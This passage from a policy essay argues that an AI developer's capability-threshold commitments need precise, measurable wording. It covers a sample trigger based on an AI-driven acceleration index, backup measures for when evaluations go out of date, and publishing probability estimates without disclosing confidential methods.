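All of these rules depend on clear wording. Anthropic could replace "observe or expect" with, for example, "We will act if there is at least a 25% chance that, in the 12 months to 31 December 2027, our AECI score will rise at least twice as fast as in its fastest stretch before 2025." The company would have to publish how it measures that stretch and justify the cut-off year, since choosing 2025 assumes that AI contributed little before then. But two people with the same data could at least tell whether they disagreed about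 how likely the rise is or about what the question means.

Fixed wording can go out of date. Anthropic relied on a staff survey in February because its models had become too capable for its tests, and any index could become outdated in the same way. The developer should name a substitute measure in advance. If it has to change the definition while its estimate is close to the threshold, it can apply both the old and new definitions in the next two reports and act if either is met. Readers can then see whether the change affected the result.

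Confidentiality need not prevent any of this. A developer can keep its training data and research methods secret and still let outside evaluators publish a single number. In August, the public would have learned far more from "a 45% chance that we have passed a factor of 2" than from "not yet", and competitors would have gained almost nothing to copy.
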